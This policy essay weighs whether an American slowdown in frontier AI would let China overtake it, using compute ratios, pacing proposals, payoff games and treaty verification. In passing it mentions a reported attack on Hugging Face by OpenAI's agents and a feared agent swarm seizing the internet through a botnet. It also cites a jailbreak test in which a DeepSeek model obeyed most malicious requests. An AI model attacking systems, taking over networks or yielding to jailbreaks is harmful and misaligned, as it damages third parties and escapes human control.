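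In a 1967 speech that Recorded Future quotes, President Lyndon Johnson said of this period, "We were harboring fears we didn't need to harbor." He was arguing that the satellites had been worth their cost because they showed that the United States had been building things it did not need.

Analysts of Chinese AI cannot expect such a clear answer from satellites. They can count missiles in a photograph of a missile site, but they cannot tell from a photograph of a data centre how capable the models inside are. The closest equivalent is an independent test of the model itself, which outsiders can run only once a Chinese laboratory has released it or given them access.

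## What an American slowdown would do to Chinese progress

An American slowdown has not yet happened, so the estimates below all describe a hypothetical situation, and many start from the same few figures. They are useful mainly for showing which assumptions lead to China overtaking the United States.

### If China kept its present speed

The common expectation that China would keep its speed and overtake treats its progress as fully independent. If that were right, the date would be easy to calculate. Suppose that both countries have been advancing equally fast and that China needs G months to reach the present American level. If American companies then cut their speed to a fraction s of what it was, China draws level after

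t = G / (1 − s) months.

The table uses two values of G. Seven months is Epoch's figure for the average lag since 2023, and 11 months is scaling01's July 2026 estimate of how long China would need to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

| American speed after the slowdown | Months to draw level if G is 7 | Months to draw level if G is 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Full halt | 7 | 11 |
| Half | 14 | 22 |
| Three-quarters | 28 | 44 |
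| Nine-tenths | 70 | 110 |

Even if Chinese progress were fully independent of American progress, the result would depend heavily on the size of the slowdown. The United States would take years to lose its lead under a mild slowdown, but would lose it within a year if it halted development.

ChinaTalk argues that an American slowdown is less dangerous than commonly expected, because Chinese progress depends partly on American progress. It estimates that China is 6 to 7 months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese laboratories could not follow American ones. A slowdown would give them less to follow. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could keep its lead through more kinds of slowdown than most people think, and could therefore regulate its own companies without first reaching an agreement with Beijing.

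*How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, reaches a similar view. It estimates that the American lead is 4 to 8 months and that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States stopped completely. If both estimates are right, Chinese laboratories would advance at only a third to two-thirds of their present speed during the halt.

That may be too slow for the first few months. Hindustan Times reports that some experts compare China to a water-skier, who can sometimes move faster than the speedboat but never overtakes it. A skier sinks when the boat stops, but Chinese laboratories could keep learning from the models that American companies had already released. They might approach the level of the best American models at nearly their normal speed, and slow down only when they needed their own ideas to go further.

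### Limits on American compute

ChinaTalk treats limits on the resources companies put into research as the most representative form of pacing. In a detailed example from AI Futures Project, American companies would have to use at least 70 per cent of their compute to serve outside customers and 25 per cent for safety research that they must publish, leaving only 5 per cent for making models more capable. Auditors with wide access inside the companies would check these shares.

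ChinaTalk uses Institute for Progress (IFP) figures in which each doubling of the compute advantage is worth 3.25 months of lead. As a rough estimate, a limit that halved the compute American companies use for research and training would cut their advantage from 16:1 to 8:1 and shorten their lead by 3.25 months.

The size of the remaining US lead depends on how much fast-following helps China catch up. It might cut the lead that compute alone would produce by a fixed 6.5 months, or it might cut that lead in half.

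| American research compute | Advantage over China | Lead from compute alone (months) | Lead left if following recovers 6.5 months | Lead left if following recovers half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 16 to 1 | 13.0 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Half | 8 to 1 | 9.8 | 3.3 | 4.9 |
| A quarter | 4 to 1 | 6.5 | 0 | 3.3 |
| A fifth | 3.2 to 1 | 5.5 | none | 2.7 |

The last column is more plausible for large cuts, because a lab that has nearly caught up has little left to copy. The table supports ChinaTalk's judgment that limits of this kind would erase a good part of the lead but probably not all of it, at least if the cut is moderate.

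AI Futures Project's limits would be aggressive. The group assumes that published safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5 per cent of compute, bringing the total to 10 per cent. A company that now spends half of its compute on improving its models would cut that share to a fifth of its current level and lose about seven and a half months, which is more than the whole measured lead. The group is confident that aggressive limits would be good from roughly the point at which AI can fully automate software engineering, which its members' median forecasts place between 2027 and 2030. Its members disagree about starting now. Some expect that to be clearly beneficial, and others think it would be neutral or slightly beneficial. The group also says that the US government could lift the limits if Chinese dominance became imminent.

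All these figures assume a single cut, after which compute grows as fast as before in both countries and keeps turning into capability at the same rate. A freeze would shrink the American lead much more than a single cut, because the loss grows every year. If half of American progress came from adding chips and the other half from better methods, a freeze on chips would shrink the lead by six months a year. China would catch up after about 13 months if it kept its own pace.

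Other ways of converting compute into time give different results. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* counts a tenfold compute advantage as one to two years, so a halving would mean a loss of 3.6 to 7.2 months. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a research institute that campaigns for limits on AI, implies a smaller loss. It combines estimates of training compute with scores on the Artificial Analysis index to estimate how fast the compute needed for a given level of performance falls. Its two main results are 16-fold and 60-fold a year. At those rates the requirement halves every 2.9 or 2 months, so a laboratory with half the compute would reach the same level that much later.

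MIRI's result also implies that a large lead in compute is less secure. If the compute needed to match a given model falls 60-fold a year, a laboratory with a sixteenth of the leader's compute could match the leader's model after about eight months. But laboratories can reduce the compute they need by distilling stronger models as well as by inventing better methods, so the estimate may already include some of the help that a slowdown would remove.

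### Growth in Chinese compute

The ratio between the two countries' compute would also change if China's grew faster. If American research compute stayed fixed while China's doubled every year, China would gain 3.25 months a year on IFP's scale from this alone, enough to close a 6.5-month lead in two years.

Most of the evidence suggests that China would struggle to sustain such growth without American chips. 80,000 Hours expects those chips to provide about two-thirds of China's AI computing power at the end of 2027, and says the United States produces about 50 times as much AI computing power as China.

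Washington could also offset part of the time lost to pacing by tightening its controls. Remote access provides nearly a quarter of China's compute and smuggled chips another fifth, according to IFP figures reported by Mint. Based on the formula, losing all of their remote access would set Chinese laboratories back about 1.3 months. Losing the smuggled chips as well would raise the delay to 2.8 months, almost as much as the United States would lose by halving its own research compute. However, chips already smuggled in will keep working, so the second loss would come slowly.

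The controls would matter more during a slowdown than they do now. If American companies bought fewer chips for research, data centres abroad would have more chips to rent out, and Chinese customers would be eager to rent them. The AI Futures Project's proposal partly avoids this, since American companies would keep their chips and use them to serve customers.

### Limits on automated research

American companies increasingly use AI to do AI research, from writing code to choosing experiments. A government could slow progress by limiting this use without limiting compute. AI Futures Project suggests that, for research, companies use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier.

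Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months, or nine if ChinaTalk is right about unreleased models. Under the nine-month rule, Chinese researchers would therefore have AI assistants roughly as good as their American competitors', and slightly better ones just after a strong Chinese release. American companies would still have far more compute for running the assistants and testing their ideas.

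How much the rule would slow research depends on how much these assistants speed it up, which is disputed. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic's models worked on an open problem in AI safety for about as long as two human researchers. The models improved performance by 97 per cent and the people by 23 per cent. But the paper found only limited evidence that such work is already making models improve faster overall. Anthropic's own tests showed its Mythos models on a steeper trend, whereas Epoch's index had shown no recent acceleration by August 2026.

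A much larger effect could come once AI does all of the research. Better AI would then design still better AI, and progress might accelerate even with a fixed stock of chips. This is known as a "software intelligence explosion". *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, a study by the research group Forethought, argues that this is probably possible because AI software has been improving faster than the research effort behind it has grown. A second Forethought study, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimates a chance of about 60 per cent that such an explosion would compress at least three years of progress into one year, and about 40 per cent that it would do so within four months.

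If automating AI research sped up progress, a small lead would be worth much more than it is today. If the United States automated its research six months before China and then advanced three times as fast as before, American companies would make 18 months' worth of progress at today's speed before China automated its own. If halving their compute beforehand had cut that lead to three months, they would make only nine months' worth. If automation instead produced three years of progress in four months, a six-month lead would let the United States complete the whole jump before China began.

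This is the most serious objection to slowing down shortly before automation, since a cut that loses three months now could lose far more later. If American companies slowed down so much that China automated first, China would gain the same advantage.

However, a limit that applies only after automation might not slow the United States below today's speed. Fist and colleagues note that paced research could still be much faster than current research. If American companies could triple their speed but a rule allowed them only to double it, their lead over Chinese laboratories that had not automated would keep growing.

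The explosion may be weaker than these figures suggest. An article listed on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* points out that even millions of automated researchers would have to divide up their work, coordinate it and combine the results. A shortage of compute for experiments could also hold them back, more severely in China. The follower could then shorten the lead again by stealing the leader's new methods.

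### Longer delays before release

In ChinaTalk's second scenario, American companies develop models at the same speed but test them longer before releasing them. ChinaTalk does not count this as pacing, because capabilities inside the companies still grow at the same rate. It estimates that longer delays would probably preserve the true gap and might widen it.

Consider an American model that is finished in January 2027. If its developer released it at once, and the lag stayed at seven months, a Chinese laboratory would match it in August. A six-month delay moves the release to July. What happens next depends on how the Chinese laboratory makes its progress:

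- If it relies entirely on released American models, it also falls six months behind its earlier schedule and catches up in February 2028. The true gap has grown to 13 months.
- If it is fully independent, it still catches up in August 2027, a month after the release. The true gap is still seven months.

The answer probably lies between the two. A delay doesn't bring China closer to the best model that exists in either case. In ChinaTalk's example, if fast following is worth about six months and American companies hold their models back six months longer, Chinese laboratories lose about six months of fresh models to learn from.

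During the first six months, the public would see no new American models, while Chinese companies continued to release theirs. A fully independent Chinese laboratory would seem to be only a month behind in July 2027. Since most estimates of the lag use release dates, journalists could report that China had caught up even as the true gap stayed the same or grew. A government that introduced delays would need to measure unreleased models as well, or it might abandon the policy because of a change only in the public rankings.

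Delaying a model's release would also block some forms of copying that current safeguards miss. Companies can hide a model's reasoning but not the code it writes for customers, and ChinaTalk explains that Chinese laboratories can test this code and train on what works. Researchers have also trained models to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Outsiders can't use either method on a model that hasn't been released.

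A company could combine a delay with a cut in compute. Halving research compute would reduce a lead of 6.5 months to about 3.3, and a delay that set China back a full six months would then raise it to about nine. Even if the delay had only half that effect, the true lead would be 6.3 months, almost the same as before. This calculation leaves out theft and assumes that the two effects add up, but it shows how an American slowdown could leave China no closer to the frontier.

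### Stolen models

This changes if someone steals an unreleased model's weights, the trained parameters that are enough to run it. If a thief copied the model in the example above in March 2027, China would have it after two months, whatever its release date. Delaying the release longer could make matters worse, because the company would have to guard a valuable model for longer before anyone else could use it.

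AI Futures Project argues for slowing down on the grounds that American companies are far from secure against the intelligence services of a major state. If they race to build very powerful AI, China could steal it almost immediately. A slower pace would give them time to improve their security before they had the most valuable models, so on this view a slowdown might increase the lead that eventually matters. The argument only works if companies use the time to improve security, which a limit on compute would not by itself make them do.

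The United States would keep some advantage even if China stole a model, because China would still need large numbers of chips to serve the model to many users or develop it further. But a few copies might be enough for an attack on computer systems.

### Talent, customers and time

Researchers could leave American companies if a slowdown made their work less interesting. Qian thinks this would matter little during a slowdown. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. Chinese companies pay much less, and their shortage of chips gives researchers less freedom to test ideas. The current movement of people could even favour the United States, since a Shanghai investor told Mint that Chinese engineers without chips might take other jobs or emigrate. But the 87 researchers stayed while American companies were advancing at full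 speed, so their decision is weaker evidence of what researchers would do during a long pause.

Customers could move to Chinese laboratories more quickly than researchers could. ChinaTalk accepts that American companies would lose revenue but doubts that all of it would go to Chinese laboratories. Chip shortages at Alibaba and Tencent support that doubt, because a company without spare chips cannot easily take on millions of new users. Open-weight models are an exception, since customers can run them on their own computers or rent them from an American cloud provider, though the Chinese developer may then gain influence but earn little.

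Nearly all of these estimates depend on how long the slowdown lasts. During a slowdown of a few months, China would have to work with the chips and staff it already has. Over several years, it could build better chips, train more researchers and rely less on American methods. Formulas based on today's compute ratio are therefore much better suited to a six-month slowdown than to a five-year one. Astral Codex Ten says Chinese planners expect catching up in chip production to take about ten years. AI Futures Project thinks a slowdown by the United States alone could provide about a year of extra time at most, while an international agreement could provide years or even decades.

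### What would test the estimates

The most important assumption is how much Chinese laboratories gain from following American ones. That gain determines whether Chinese laboratories would keep their pace if American models stopped improving, and whether delaying American releases would widen the true gap or only hide it. mtslive's newsletter article *America First* argues for slowing down without China but acknowledges that its argument is speculation. It calls for measuring how much of each new foreign model's ability comes from public American models, and no such measure exists yet.

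Events in late 2026 provide partial evidence, since American companies are blocking distillation and Washington is restricting rented chips. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that Z.ai missed its November release date for GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters. An unnamed source attributes part of the delay to better safeguards against distillation. Another says that Moonshot usually goes six months between major releases but expects that to become 12 months or more if it loses all its computing power abroad, and that Kimi K4 might not appear until the middle of 2027.

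These accounts suggest that Chinese AI progress depends more on the United States than claims that it is unstoppable imply. But they come from anonymous sources, and the companies have reasons to blame Washington for a late model. Moonshot denies that distillation produced Kimi K3's gains. Z.ai still released GLM-5.4 in the meantime. It is built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and the company says it performs like models three or four times as large.

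The two restrictions should take effect at different times. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan explains that blocking distillation first affects the later stages of training, which companies use to improve existing models. Losing rented chips mainly affects the large early training runs for new flagship models. Some data centres that already serve Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get permission to continue. If minor updates became noticeably weaker before then, lost access to American models' answers would be a more likely cause than lost chips.

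Over a longer period, Epoch's index could provide a clearer test. The best Chinese score rose from 139.7 in January 2025 to 157.3 in July 2026, or about 12 points a year. At that rate it would reach about 169 in July 2027. If IFP is right and the safeguards hold, the Chinese lag should instead grow from about 6.5 months towards 13. If the lag took a year to reach 13 months, the best Chinese score would rise only half as fast, to about 163 in July 2027. That six-point difference is larger than the margin of error of about 2.5 points that Epoch gave for Kimi K3.

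A score near 163 would still be hard to interpret, because the loss of chips could have caused part of the slowdown. A score near 169 would be more informative, because it would mean that Chinese laboratories had kept their speed with fewer American answers and chips. Anyone who expects an American slowdown to hold them back would then have to explain that result.

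## How the claim is used in arguments over restraint

The claim that China will not slow down does not by itself show that the United States should carry on at full speed. Opponents of restraint combine it with two further premises, which they rarely spell out:

1. China will not slow down, whatever the United States does.
2. A slower United States would therefore lose its lead.
3. Losing the lead would be worse than the risks of developing AI at full speed.

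They conclude that the United States should not restrain its AI development at all, which is more than the premises support. Even if all three premises are true, they count only against a slowdown long enough to use up the lead. A safety test that delays each model by a few weeks would not use it up. The premises also leave open what the United States should do if China agreed to slow down at the same time.

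The main positions in the American debate differ over which premises they accept.

| Position | Will China keep its pace? | Would a slower United States lose its lead? | Is losing the lead worse than the risks of speed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pacing within the lead | Yes, unless chip controls slow it | Only if it slows by more than the lead | Both are grave dangers |
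| Regulation without China | Not fully, since it learns from American models | Not under moderate limits | Undecided |
| Verified agreement | Not if each side can check the other | Yes, if it slowed alone for years | No |
| Race talk drives the race | It is not racing to AGI in the first place | Depends on what "lead" means | Nobody has shown this |

### The case against any slowdown

Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to a Reuters report that Kumari cites. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter", according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. Speaker Johnson, in objecting to a moratorium, likewise assumes that China would use the time to get ahead.

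The best argument for this view is military. Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail*, an influential early statement of it, predicts that superintelligence would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. A country one year behind would in effect be fighting with weapons more than ten years out of date. Supporters can add that a country in the lead can still slow down if it finds that AI is becoming dangerous, while one that has fallen behind may never catch up.

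The educator Stefan Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But in *The Race to What?* (2026), he objects that people who fear a Chinese lead seldom explain which capabilities they mean or how a small advantage in models would become military domination. Manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics also decide wars. He asks why we should assume that the United States would still control AI if it became powerful enough to outweigh all of these.

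Opponents of a slowdown have to assume that AI will be powerful enough to decide a war, yet easy enough to control even if companies develop it at full speed. Trump's position is consistent because he has called fear of AI a "hoax", but the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents makes that claim harder to believe.

AI companies and their investors gain most directly from this position. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that roughly 40 per cent of the stock market depends on expectations about AI, and that Americans hold a record one-third of their wealth in those shares. A slowdown that disappointed investors would hurt many people outside the industry, which gives politicians a reason to oppose it that is unrelated to China.

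### Pacing within the American lead

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) agrees that losing the lead would be dangerous but thinks the present speed is dangerous too, for two reasons. First, AI has been advancing much faster since the summer of 2026 because it increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Second, he fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

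He thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers of later ones. Now he believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, as banks do with some of their supervisors.
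- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law stands in the way.
- Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* reports that Amodei wants the democracies' lead to be as large as possible to make room for a slowdown. If Chinese progress is fully independent, American companies working at three-quarters speed use up a seven-month lead in 28 months. In that time they make 21 months' worth of progress, seven fewer than at full speed. A milder slowdown takes longer to use up the lead, but the total delay is still seven months.

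That is a problem for Amodei, who says the lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A lead that short cannot provide a year or two unless Chinese progress slows as well. Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper from May 2026, suggests that Washington might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if it closed the loopholes in its chip controls and stopped distillation. But Anthropic wants that lead for military security and bargaining power over Beijing, and the United States would no longer have it for those purposes if it used all of it to slow down.

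Anthropic also argues that a close race would make AI less safe, because companies would skip tests and governments would hesitate to regulate. It adds that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results by 2025. In a CAISI test, one version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking method, compared with 8 per cent for American models. These figures support the view that a Chinese lead would make misuse more likely. They are weaker evidence about loss of control, since a model that refuses every malicious request could still pursue aims of its own.

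In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposed legislation. One of its five principles is a 60-to-90-day waiting period before a company could use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version and delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

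These measures would use up little of the lead. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, an article for AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) estimates that the legal waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. The 14-day version would delay the same milestones by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, since its other research continues. These are medians from a model with wide uncertainty. If they are roughly right, the United States would keep most of its lead under the proposed law, but it would gain much less time than the year or two that Amodei wants.

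The second difficulty with Amodei's plan is political, because the chip controls that would make pacing possible may also make Beijing less willing to join the global step. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that China's commerce ministry called his essay proof that Washington wants "technological hegemony".

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the plan. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University points out that the company competes with Chinese open models, which would suffer from tighter controls. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the start-up Argil, argues that rules only large companies can afford to follow would let those companies keep others out. An opinion piece in The Daily Wire accuses Anthropic of exploiting real security risks to entrench its own position. Anthropic's shares rose by about 8 per cent on the day of the second essay,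 according to a Reuters report relayed by Michael Parekh's newsletter, so investors apparently did not expect the plan to badly hurt the company.

But delay also hurts Anthropic. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in an industry whose American leaders are seldom more than a few months apart, and Google released four new Gemini models between mid-October and mid-November. One company's restraint mainly helps its American competitors, so Amodei has a reason to want a law. He would profit from some parts of the plan, which is a reason to check his figures but not to assume they are wrong.

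### Regulation without China

Some supporters of restraint think the United States could slow down more than Amodei proposes, without waiting for Beijing, and still keep its lead. They argue, in part, that Chinese laboratories would have fewer American advances to learn from. Parrack (2026) adds an argument based on compute in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research group Forethought.

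Parrack thinks America's lead of a few months in models matters less than its roughly nine-to-one advantage in compute. He estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, which would make its research about 1.9 times as fast if both had equally good models. Speed rises less than compute because researchers cannot do everything in parallel. Even if the lead in models disappeared, the American laboratory could match the Chinese one's pace with less than a third of its compute and use the rest for safety, security and customers.

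The chips not used for research would be valuable too. Suppose China has one unit of compute and the United States has nine. If each put half a unit into research, the United States would have 8.5 units left to run AI for its economy and armed forces, and China would have half a unit, a ratio of 17 to 1. With the more cautious national ratio of five to one, the United States would still have nine times as much left as China.

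Parrack also argues that pacing might slow developers less than it appears to, because accidents also cause delays. OpenAI lost weeks to months in 2026 through forced pauses and a cancelled release. He compares careful developers to long-distance runners who finish sooner by not starting too fast.

The argument is weaker if China concentrates its compute in one project. If the largest Chinese laboratory holds less than about 29 per cent of the national total, a single project with all of China's chips would have more compute than the leading American laboratory. Parrack recognises both this danger and the danger that export controls fail. There is no sign yet of such concentration, but a long American slowdown would give Beijing time to arrange it.

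Regulators would also have to decide how much risk to accept. AI Futures Project describes an ideal system in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government sets a maximum, for example a 1 per cent chance of existential catastrophe per month. A monthly risk of 1 per cent would add up to about 11 per cent over a year. The group acknowledges that such a system would need more preparation than simpler limits.

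Companies with many paying customers would lose least from a cap on research compute, because they could use the spare chips to serve those customers. The same cap would hurt a start-up with no product much more. Firms that audit and evaluate AI would gain business.

### An agreement that both countries can check

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to the Institute for Progress, it called on the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that many signatories wanted only the option of slowing down later, not a pause. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes a statement in which OpenAI supported the letter and said that AI might one day advance so fast that the world would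 need to pace it.

The case for preparing that option does not depend on whether China would accept a limit today. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues for being able to restrain AI when safety requires it, and that even limited success could make a significant difference. It also lists the risks of doing this badly, including losing ground to authoritarian states, political backlash, and "overhangs", in which progress builds up during a pause and then reaches society all at once. The Institute for Progress supports some preparation but calls the term "pacing" vague. It warns against taking a slowdown lightly, because more advanced AI could bring large benefits.

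Lifland wants to go much further. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far more time than the American lead could provide. He therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to build superintelligence regardless, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing.

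This plan would test the claim that China will not slow down. But the United States would be using up its lead during the talks, and China would have an incentive to prolong them if its own laboratories were still advancing. A pause with a fixed end date, well before the lead ran out, would limit that loss.

AI companies would probably lose the most from a treaty limiting AI development, since their investors expect rapid growth. But sellers of cheaper models just behind the frontier might gain, because no better product would appear to replace theirs. Many of those sellers are Chinese, which gives Beijing one commercial reason to consider a limit.

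### Whether talk of a race drives the race

In a 2025 article in The Wire China, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge and the independent researcher Kristy Loke reject the idea that the US and China are in a race. They argue that American companies are racing each other to AGI and using China as a justification. The companies have cited the Chinese threat when asking for new energy infrastructure, an end to state regulation and access to copyrighted data. OpenAI warned that otherwise "America loses, as does the success of democratic AI".

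Some firms have profited directly from Washington's interest in military AI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the data company Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion and that Scale, which prepares training data, won a $249 million Defense Department deal in 2022. It also attributes the Biden administration's chip controls partly to a belief that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance.

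Talk of a race can then reinforce itself. Washington restricts chip exports because it fears China is racing, Beijing responds with a campaign for self-reliance, and Americans take the campaign as proof of the race. American policy may have made China's chip programme more urgent, but it did not create it. Anthropic notes that Beijing launched its Made in China 2025 strategy and its national chip fund years before the controls.

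A lobbyist's motives also do not settle whether the lobbyist is right. Chinese laboratories are competing to build the best models they can, regardless of what OpenAI tells Congress. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke have a stronger case about the Chinese government, whose published plans give little support to the idea that it is racing to build AGI. If Washington accepted their view, chip sellers that want to return to the Chinese market would benefit, as would Chinese laboratories that want those chips.

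### Why beliefs about China's intentions matter

A small game shows how much depends on what each side expects. Suppose that the United States and China each choose between restraint and racing, and that both value the outcomes in the same way. The American payoffs are:

| | China restrains itself | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States restrains itself | 4 | 0 |
| United States races | 3 | 2 |

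Let p be the probability that China restrains itself. The average payoffs for the United States are

restraint: 4p + 0 × (1 − p) = 4p

racing: 3p + 2 × (1 − p) = p + 2.

Restraint is better when 4p is greater than p + 2, where p is the probability that China shows restraint. That requires p to be above two-thirds, so two people who agree about everything else should choose differently if one puts p at 60 per cent and the other at 70 per cent: the first should want to race and the second to hold back. Both countries would prefer mutual restraint, but each may race because it expects the other to, so in this game claims that a race is inevitable can cause one.

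If the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, racing is worth 5p + 2 × (1 − p) = 3p + 2, which is greater than 4p for every possible p. The United States should then race even if it is certain that China will hold back, so reassurance about China's intentions would make no difference. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing but both end up worse off than under mutual restraint.

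Which of the two games applies depends on whether winning alone is better than stopping together. Bessent's remark implies that the winner would gain a very large prize, which fits the second game. Those who think a lone racer would probably lose control of its AI should conclude that the first game applies. Testing Chinese models and counting chips cannot show which game is the right one.

That evidence does bear on the payoff for restraint alone. If Chinese laboratories slow down when they have less to follow, the United States loses less by restraining itself alone than the table shows. In the first game, if that payoff were 1 instead of 0, the United States would need only an even chance of Chinese restraint to justify its own. If it were 2, restraint would never be the worse choice. In the second game, racing would still be better at a payoff of 1.

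China may value the outcomes differently from the United States. For a ban on a few plainly dangerous systems, the first game seems to describe both countries better. If the proposal were a cap on total compute, Beijing might prefer an open race to mutual restraint and refuse the cap regardless of what it expected Washington to do.

A preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute models an AI race in which the leader and the follower can make different choices. According to The New Indian Express, the model depends on the gap in capabilities, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control and uncertainty about whether the prize exists. In one possible outcome, the leader pauses while the follower sprints to catch up. In the model, this ends when the follower comes to see a catastrophe as more harmful, not when it has fewer chips. If that holds in practice, evidence about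 accidents could influence China's choice more than export controls would, although controls could still limit what a sprint achieved.

### "Racing to the Precipice"

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman studied the related question of how much safety competing teams would give up to win. In their model, each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so every precaution slows a team down. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

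A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e measures "enmity". If e is 1, a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. With two teams that know nothing about either team's capability, each chooses

s = μ / (2e), up to a maximum of 1.

If both capabilities are public, the leader's safety depends on the size of its lead, Δ:

s = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1.

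If the leader were any more cautious, the follower could win by taking greater risks. When μ and e (enmity) are both 1, teams without information choose a safety level of one-half, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With public information, the average lead is one-third, so the average chance of disaster rises to 67 per cent. Leaders who find they are far ahead become more careful, but close races are more common, and in those the leader gives up most of its precautions. Halving the enmity removes the risk when teams have no information and lowers it to about 42 per cent when information is public.

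The model supports Amodei's point that a large lead leaves room for caution. It also supports concerns about hostile language, since enmity makes teams take more risks. And it suggests that news that a Chinese AI model is only weeks behind, even if accurate, could encourage American companies to cut corners.

But these results depend on strong assumptions. In the model, one team wins everything, only the winner's precautions matter, and each team makes a single choice. No team learns from another, as Chinese laboratories do from American ones, and safety work never saves time, as Parrack thinks it can. The teams also cannot make an agreement and inspect each other, so the finding about information applies to knowledge of a rival's capabilities, not to checks on whether a rival is keeping its promises.

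### What verification could replace trust

Inspection can change the second game, in which racing always pays. Suppose that each country has a probability d of discovering that the other is cheating in time to resume its own development, so that both end up with 2. Cheating against a country that keeps its promise is then worth

5 × (1 − d) + 2d = 5 − 3d,

which is less than the 4 for mutual restraint once d exceeds one-third. The honest country is also better protected, with an average of 2d instead of 0 if the other cheats. If d is one-half, restraint pays when the chance that the other side restrains itself exceeds two-thirds, the same threshold as in the first game. Inspectors do not have to catch every violation, but they have to catch enough of them early.

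How reliably countries could detect violations depends on the limit. The New Indian Express notes that the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 did not ban underground nuclear tests, which other countries could not reliably detect from a distance. Amodei cites SALT, the Cold War agreements that capped missiles, as his model for a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, but satellites cannot show whether the AI in a data centre is training its successor.

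Inspectors would therefore need to count inputs or enter the facilities. They could start with chips, which come from a few factories, and compare sales records with what they find in declared data centres. Satellite images could reveal large undeclared sites. Inside a declared site, they could examine logs and repeat samples of a training run to check that the computers did what the operator reported. Resident evaluators like those Amodei proposes could watch for secret projects and talk to staff.

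Each method has gaps. Estimates of how many chips have been smuggled into China vary so widely that inspectors could not easily tell whether China's first declaration was complete. A limit on compute would become looser as laboratories found ways to do more with each chip. Both governments would worry that inspectors might learn military or commercial secrets.

Anthropic has recognised that a general slowdown would be demanding. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the company wants laboratories to be able to confirm that nobody is secretly using a pause to get ahead. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* doubts that governments could build a system for verifying this in time. Amodei would accept weaker verification for narrower agreements, as long as breaking one would not give a country a decisive military advantage.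 He suggests starting with a ban on certain dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, followed by tests for acute risks and a global standards body. A speed limit would come later, and he considers a broad limit on AI development unlikely because the incentive to cheat could be enormous.

The Institute for Progress recommends using the US-China dialogue to prepare verification measures now. It also wants national AI institutes to develop the technical means for verification, which would be useful even if the two governments had not yet agreed on any limit.

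A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI considers whether the United States and China could promise to share their best models. Copying a model costs almost nothing, so neither country would gain a decisive advantage from building the best one. However, the United States would still have several times as many chips to run the shared models on, and each country would need to verify that the other had not kept a better model for itself.
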